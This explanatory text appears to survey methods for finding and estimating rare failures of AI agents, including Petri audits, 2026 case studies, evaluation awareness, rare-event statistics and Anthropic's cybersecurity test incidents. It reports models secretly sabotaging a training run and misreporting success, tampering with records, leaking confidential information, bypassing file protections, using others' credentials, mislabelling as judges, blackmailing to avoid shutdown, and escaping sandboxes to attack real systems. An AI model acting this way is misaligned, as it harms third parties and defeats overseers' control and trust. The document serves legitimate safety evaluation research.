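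A search that rewards only failure may find tasks that no agent could complete. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) addresses this by also giving each task to a separate planning program. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the agent is at fault. On an aircraft task, the planner solved 9,975 of 10,000 generated situations, found three impossible, and ran out of time on 22. Dilemmas posed to a language model are harder to check this way, because testers must first agree on what the model should have done.

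### Scenario testing with an automated auditor

To test a language model's choices, testers write a situation that contains a temptation or a conflict, let the model act in it with simulated tools, and grade the transcript. The late refund request with the offer about the review could be an example. The tools return invented responses, so no money moves if the agent issues the refund.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of this. A tester writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes the situation and the behaviour to look for. One model, the auditor, plays the customer and supplies the tools' responses. The model under test, called the target, decides what to do. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

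Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions. In the published comparison, two auditors each ran each instruction once on every target model, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

Anthropic recommends trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. The reasoning is similar to that of Uesato and colleagues, since testing a weaker model can show whether a situation leads to misbehavior at all. It also has the same weakness, because the seeds that make older models misbehave may not be the ones that make newer models misbehave.

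Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, partly so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover and the release of Petri 3.0 to May 2026.

### The summer 2026 case studies

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures in models from six companies. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them, and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour. For three of the resulting scenarios, they ran the same setup 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify each outcome.

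In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment because it believes the training would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The project's leader has overruled the agent. In the main transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed an input so that the training had no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions.

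In the second scenario, a founder who is closing a company has paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run it refused to send the figure, and in a third it warned the lawyer and investors from the founder's laptop. Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure too, because the agent took irreversible action with private information and could have been wrong about the founder's guilt. Training a model to fight fraud harder might therefore replace one failure with another.

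In the third, Claude Opus 4.5 works at a fictional version of Anthropic that is about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers tell Claude to drop the matter, and the system blocks its email to outside auditors. Claude then gives a hesitant employee the evidence and helps her word a post to researchers at other companies.

These are the counts for eight of the models, each out of 20 runs:

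| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Openly blocked or altered it | Tampered with company records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
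| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

How a model compares with others depends heavily on the scenario. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always altered the records, while Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. One explanation is that Grok 4.3 tends to do as its user asks, which is right in the experiment scenario but wrong in the one about records.

The last column leaves out coaching, the behaviour that made the third scenario interesting. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to detect an agent coaching an employee, so they counted only cases in which the model itself sent the information. Opus 4.5 scored 0 out of 20 even though it did coach an employee.

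### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics can object that these situations are too artificial to matter. In the terms of adaptive stress testing, the tester has found a failure without showing that any likely path leads to it. The objection is strongest against a 2025 study in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic deliberately left those models no other way to achieve their goals, and noted that they preferred ethical means when they had any.

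This criticism applies less to the 2026 scenarios because the models could refuse openly, and often did. But the scenarios are still elaborate. In the sabotage case, the agent learned from its instructions and the message history that it had worked on the project for two months, objected twice, and then lost permission to post in the discussion.

Simpler and more natural tests have produced milder results. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be aware of their situation or to pursue goals. This suggests that much of the danger depends on the instructions an agent gets from the people who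 deploy it.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) made their tests more natural by starting from real work. They took 100 recorded coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one partway through. An auditor then continued the session as the user would, while steering it towards one of three situations. Lim and Neo ran three models on all 100 sessions in each situation, for a total of 900 audits. The judge read the whole transcript but graded only what happened after the cut.

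In one situation, the agent's login fails and a colleague's credentials are available, much as a stray token was at PocketOS. The models used them in 1% to 6% of audits. In another situation, the user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31% of audits, about twice the next-highest rate.

In the remaining situation, the agent needs to edit a file that someone has marked as read-only. All three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. That figure is hard to interpret, because an agent might reasonably think the file was marked read-only by mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13% of audits. Those cases are much better evidence of a bad choice than the earlier results, because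 the rule made it clear that the protection was intentional.

A judge that compared these audits with other real sessions mistook them for the real one 42% of the time. The sessions they came from scored 43%, and audits that Petri built from scratch scored 29%. The comparison used only ten of the sessions, but it suggests that starting from a real session makes the simulated part that follows much more believable.

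### Models that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest model did best.

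This measures what models can do when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also point out that recognition could bias a result in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly altered the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites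 earlier experiments in which the effects on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Test designers have responded by removing giveaways. Petri 2.0 added a program that checks the auditor's moves and asks for a rewrite when one is implausible. Together with better seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%. An add-on to Petri 3.0 called Dish runs the target inside the same software customers use. The target then sees its real system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor still makes up the tools' responses, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*.

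More realistic tests do not always give different results. When Anthropic researchers gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the share of audits that a judge mistook for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their coding tasks did not change significantly. For that behaviour at least, the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading.

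Testers usually count only the suspicions of being tested that models state. Of Lim and Neo's 900 audits, five contained an uncertain suspicion and none a definite one, compared with one in 100 of the real sessions. These low counts are encouraging, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

### Graders that give the wrong answer

In another case study from their report, Lynch and colleagues tested models as judges. They gave the models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to decide only whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

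Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered "yes" in 74% of 90 calls when the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train future models out of refusals like the one in the transcript. The figure fell to 3% when the prompt said that a "yes" would be used to train them out of complying. Other Claude models showed the same pattern, and sometimes acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning before giving the wrong label. Four models from other companies were wrong in 1% to 14% of calls, but the transcripts featured values that Claude models hold strongly, so the comparison favors the other companies' models.

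A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors, though several judges then declined to answer. Letting judges decline explicitly also helped, but some Claude models still gave the wrong label in up to 27% of calls. An auditing team can also avoid telling the judge what the labels are for, and can use judges from several companies, as Petri 2.0 does.

The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. A person who checked 30 of Lim and Neo's audits disagreed with the judge on three of the ten in which the user only asked questions, and agreed on every other case they could decide. In those three, the agent had edited comments or documentation, which the judge counted as an unrequested change and the person did not. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter definition. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the failures in the question-only audits would count.

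A good way to check the whole procedure is to plant failures and see whether it finds them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's methods on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse the harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything, so the result is weak evidence that the methods would catch a model that hides its intentions.

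### When the search finds nothing

An agent may pass a test only because it never encountered the temptation. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials. Anthropic had a similar problem with Petri 2.0, where some models overlooked the temptations once they were made subtler. Testers should count such runs separately, because they don't show whether the agent would have resisted.

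Small changes to a scenario can also make a failure disappear. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the leak scenario, but it leaked more in earlier versions, in which the human go-between was more active. Lynch and colleagues had refined their scenarios against a few particular models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a version in which it fails more often. Even in a version that can cause the failure, a failure that happens in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

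### Acting on a single failure

Defenders of scenario testing can accept most of these objections and still argue that one reproducible failure is enough to justify a fix, because it proves that the model can behave this way, however often it does. Lynch and colleagues likewise present their cases as early warnings and "concrete failure modes" to measure and mitigate. Researchers can also use a repeatable scenario to investigate why the model failed. Anthropic examined several explanations for the blackmail, including the possibility that its own training had accidentally encouraged it.

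The reply is most convincing when the failure is easy to fix. The sabotage succeeded because the training software did not check that its input matched the approved one. Adding that check would take little work and would also catch honest mistakes, so it is worth doing even if no real agent attempts sabotage. Withdrawing a useful product because of one contrived transcript would be much harder to justify without knowing roughly how often the failure happens.

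Retraining the model is a less certain fix, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was 0% but rose when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. After retraining, testers should repeat the original scenario and also try new ones that the developers did not use in training.

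## Estimating how often a failure will happen

Most tests of a reasonably good agent end without a single failure. Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on 2,000 realistic emails and every decision is right. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. As Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, "zero is not a rate". The result does give the shop an upper limit on the true rate, and more runs without a failure would lower that limit.

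### What a clean test rules out

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can look for the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that n clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The shop's 2,000 emails rule out rates above about 1 in 670. The table shows how many clean runs stricter claims need and what those runs would cost at an assumed ten cents each.

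| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million |

A test that allows one failure needs more runs. When exactly one run fails, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 47,000 runs to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

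Measuring a rate takes far more runs than ruling out a high one. A tester who wants a standard error of 10% of the rate needs to see about 100 failures, which means about a million runs if the agent fails once in 10,000. This matters when a team wants to know whether a fix worked. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a model to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Both the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so it took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

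### The limit for critical systems

This kind of test would take far too long to verify the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two papers published in 1993 drew the same conclusion for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

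Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident anyone should be about the future after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A refund agent that has handled 30,000 emails without a mistake therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of making no mistakes in the next 30,000, and a 1 in 11 chance of making none in the next 300,000.

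An observer with good reasons to trust the system could start from a more favourable belief. But Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. If engineers want to conclude that a system has even odds of lasting a million hours, and can test it for only a thousand, they must essentially believe this before they start testing.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain rarely appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite records from a command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

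Redundancy might also make failures rarer. If two separately built programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs, and harm occurs only if both fail, the combined rate would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, redundancy helped much less than that. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. The same objection applies to having one AI model check another, especially if both learned from similar data.

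Computers have since made long tests much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. They argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

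If an AI agent handles one request an hour in normal use, its developers can still test it on years' worth of requests in a day by running many copies in a simulator. But the estimate depends on how accurately the judge identifies failures. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. One that wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million runs, and somebody would have to read them.

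### Rare failures in heavy use

A failure rate that sounds negligible may be intolerable when an AI system is used at scale. If an agent fails once in a million runs and customers start ten million runs a day, it fails about ten times a day. A test of 30,000 runs with no failures would not rule out a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million event happens about 2,500 times a day.

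Under the rule of three, developers who want to show that a system will average less than one failure over some period need three times as many clean runs as the system will have uses in that period. A shop that gets 100 refund requests a day needs 300 clean runs to show that it should expect less than one failure a day, and about 110,000 to show that it should expect less than one a year. A service that gets 2.5 billion messages a day needs 7.5 billion clean runs even to show that it should expect less than one failure a day.

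No developer will run that many tests before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer runs. One approach is to make the failure happen more often and correct the estimate accordingly. Another is to measure how close each test came to failing and extrapolate.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a coding agent clears old records out of a database. In one task in 1,000, it decides to delete records instead of archiving them. One in 1,000 of those times, it chooses the whole table instead of only the old records. The probability of losing the whole table in any one task is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the failure would almost certainly not occur in 1,000 ordinary runs.

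A tester who can alter the model makes each bad choice come up half the time. The altered agent now deletes the table in a quarter of its runs, or about 250 times in 1,000. These failures are far too common, so the tester gives each one a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

0.000001 / 0.25 = 0.000004

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

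250 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This recovers the right answer of one in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Ordinary testing would need about 330 million runs to be as precise. The technique, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average for any alteration, as long as every way of failing remains possible.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every test. Suppose the original agent can also lose the table by running a faulty backup script, which happens three times in a million tasks. The true failure rate is then four in a million. Nobody thought of the script, and the altered agent runs it wrongly only once in 100,000 tasks. In 99 tests out of 100, the tester never sees this failure and reports about one in a million, a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining test, the failure appears, usually once, with a weight of 0.3. That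 single run raises the estimate to about 300 in a million, 75 times too high. Over many tests, the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a tester who runs only one test will nearly always be falsely reassured.

Language models make this problem worse because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of 50 tokens is 10% more likely under the original model than under the altered one, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

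### One-in-a-billion events in small models

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained language models to produce rare outputs while limiting how uneven the weights became. Their method adjusts the model's parameters to balance two competing aims, making the rare event more likely and staying close to the original model's probabilities at every token. The second aim is there so that the altered model produces the event in ways the original might have. If the weights in a batch of answers become too uneven, the software automatically puts more emphasis on staying close.

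Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were appearances of a particular token, such as "Sorceress", in a continuation of "Once upon a time". They chose these harmless events because they could check the answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. Adding up the probabilities that the target token first appears at each step gives a precise reference value, even if the token never appears.

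The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, for single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. This figure includes the computation used to train the altered model, and the advantage is much larger without it. For outputs of 50 tokens, about 1,100 runs of the altered model matched the accuracy of 92 million ordinary runs.

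"Accuracy" here means that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. After training, 128 runs per estimate were nearly enough to meet this standard for GPT-2 Small on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with 95% of estimates falling within a factor of about 15. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 1.5 billion to about 1 in 7 million. This is crude, but it could still help a developer decide whether to expect a failure every week or every decade.

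The gains were much smaller for events that needed three particular tokens. Including the compute used for training, the largest gain was about 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common of these combinations, training took so much compute that ordinary sampling needed over 50 times less. Losing a database usually takes several steps, so the results for combinations are probably a better guide to the gains for agents than the 800-fold figure.

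The models were also very small by current standards. Estimating similar events took roughly four times as many runs on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues say they could not study larger models because checking the method takes so many repeated estimates, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on a leading model. The method also requires access to the model's weights (its parameters), which a business that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Each estimate applies to one fixed prompt, but a refund agent gets a different email every time.

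The tester must also find something to train on before any failure has occurred. Yang and colleagues suggest training on a step that the failure requires. If the feared failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the tester could train the model to issue delete commands more often and count only the runs in which it also had the permissions. Many of these attempts will be harmless, which wastes some runs. Training on a step that some failures skip is much more dangerous, because those failures may then never appear.

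### When the altered model fails in the wrong way

Reichherzer and colleagues tested a related method on a more practical problem, insecure code written by Qwen3-8B. Training had made the insecure code rare. They reversed the change that training had made to the model's token probabilities, and kept going past the point where training began, until failures were common. They then estimated the original rates in two ways from the same batch of 1,024 runs. The first was importance sampling. The second was extrapolation. The logarithm of the failure rate often changed in a nearly straight line as they pushed further, so they measured the rate and the slope at one point and extended the line back.

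The straight-line estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate on average when each failure took a single simple form, but its estimates were sometimes far off on longer programs. In one case the true rate was about 1 in 8,000, and its estimate was about 77 times too low because the altered model never wrote any of the faulty programs that accounted for the real failures. This is the backup-script problem from the toy example. The straight-line estimate was 31% too high in that case, but five times too high in another.

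Reichherzer and colleagues could tell which failures were missing only because they had direct counts to compare with. A tester who needs importance sampling won't have those counts. Making both estimates and distrusting them when they disagree gives some protection.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their software generates many answers at once, pauses at intervals, and makes extra copies of the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure. The copies split the original's weight equally, so they don't inflate the estimate. For example, if a partial answer with a weight of 1 in 1,000 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity to predict which partial answers will fail. Poor predictions make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate.

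### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test can measure more than whether a model passes or fails. A model that refuses a harmful request may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying, or a 1 in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It may be negligible for the average user's query, but as more people use a model, someone will eventually send a query for which it is unusually high. The paper's method forecasts how high it will be for the worst query.

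Suppose a developer tests 100 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. Going from the worst in 10 queries to the worst in 100 has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by the same proportion:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst query's chance of causing a failure |
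|---|---|---|
| 10 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which turns this pattern into a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. According to this theory, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Only experiments can show whether a model's failures follow the Gumbel distribution.

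The main experiments tested four Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. To avoid sampling billions of answers, Jones and colleagues mostly used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce one particular harmful sentence.

With 900 test queries, the forecast for the worst of 90,000 was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of forecasts, which used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, this fell to 72%. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been very far off.

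Forecasts from Jones and colleagues' method understated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did so 72% of the time. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, so a developer deciding whether to release a model could reasonably prefer a method that is usually a little too pessimistic. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best of several estimation methods changed when they penalised underestimates more heavily.

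The total risk can be high even if each query's risk is low. If 500,000 people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, there is a 39% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the failure probabilities they measured for ordinary queries with those they extrapolated for rare, dangerous ones.

They also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or more answers per query and checking each for a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied a model's instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model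 that picks an option on a questionnaire may not act that way when it has tools.

There is little evidence that the method extends to billions of queries, though Jones and colleagues expect it to and say this needs only slightly more extrapolation. They checked forecasts over at most a 1,000-fold increase in queries, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. The forecast comes from a line fitted to ten points, so a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

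### Assumptions that can break an estimate

All of these calculations depend on the test inputs resembling real use. Suppose 1% of real customers write in a language that the shop left out of its test, and the refund agent gets 1 in 50 of their emails wrong. Those errors alone give it an overall failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the rate that 30,000 test emails without a failure seemed to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

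The runs must also be independent. A team might reach 30,000 runs by giving the agent 300 emails 100 times each. If the agent's mistakes come from chance variation in its answers, the repeats are useful. But if the mistakes depend mostly on what the email contains, the team has effectively done only 300 tests, and the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Test emails written by one language model from one set of instructions can cause the same problem, since many may be near copies.

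The shop has to define a failure before it can estimate how often it happens. If its checker looks only for wrong refunds, it will pass a run in which the agent emails one customer's address to another. A clean result then sets a limit only on the rate of wrong refunds. Importance sampling depends even more on the definition, because the tester alters the model to produce one chosen failure. Searching for failures that nobody has named is a separate task, and the shop should do it first. It should also keep full records of its test runs, so that it can check them again when someone thinks of a new failure. Liu and colleagues count this reuse as an advantage of sampling from the unaltered model, because the same answers can give an unbiased estimate for a different definition of failure.

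Finally, the model in use must be the one that the team tested, and even a repair can break this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini note that most statistical models of debugging treat every fix as successful on average, although a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. In their view, the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. If the shop corrects one mistake by rewriting the refund agent's instructions, it can't simply add the next 10,000 clean emails to the 20,000 from before the change. The same is true when a supplier updates the underlying model. If the supplier does this every month and the shop can run only 3,000 tests a month, the shop can never support a claim stricter than 1 in 1,000 by testing alone.

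## Keeping failure tests from causing real damage

Gathering evidence about rare failures takes a very large number of runs, and in every run the testers invite an agent to do something harmful. If the test environment doesn't contain the agent's actions, they can harm real people, so a failure test needs its own hazard analysis.

The worst nuclear accident in history began during a safety test. On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine wanted to find out whether a turbine that was still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had disconnected the emergency core cooling system. They had also blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine lost its steam, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat,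 but they went ahead at about 200, where this type of reactor was unstable. When they pressed the shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods made the power surge, and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials first blamed the operators, and later reviews put more weight on the reactor's design, but the lessons for test design are the same either way. The planners had treated the test as an electrical matter and had not properly analysed what it could do to the reactor, and nobody called it off when the power fell below the planned minimum.

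### Four accidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data (the flag) from another machine in a fictional scenario. An outside company, Irregular, built some of the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

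On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in 141,006 runs. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth, which its first scan had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude had reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

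| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Entered an unrelated party's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
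| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system | The model stopped after recognising that the target was real |

The second row describes the most aggressive of four runs that attacked the same company. The runs in the table lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, so nobody could step in.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

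In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. Nobody had checked every route to the internet or watched the runs live, and the prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it withdrew part of the July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

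Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript prompted much of this change. Researchers showed each tool response from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package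 in 22% of replays.

The July report also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the most reassuring event in the report was probably due to chance.

All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

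### Replaying the accidents in simulation

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag task that it cannot solve within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model gets an ordinary coding task that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

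| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst of Anthropic's production models in the first column, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often, so recklessness at a sandbox boundary was not limited to one unusual model. Anthropic nonetheless describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications.

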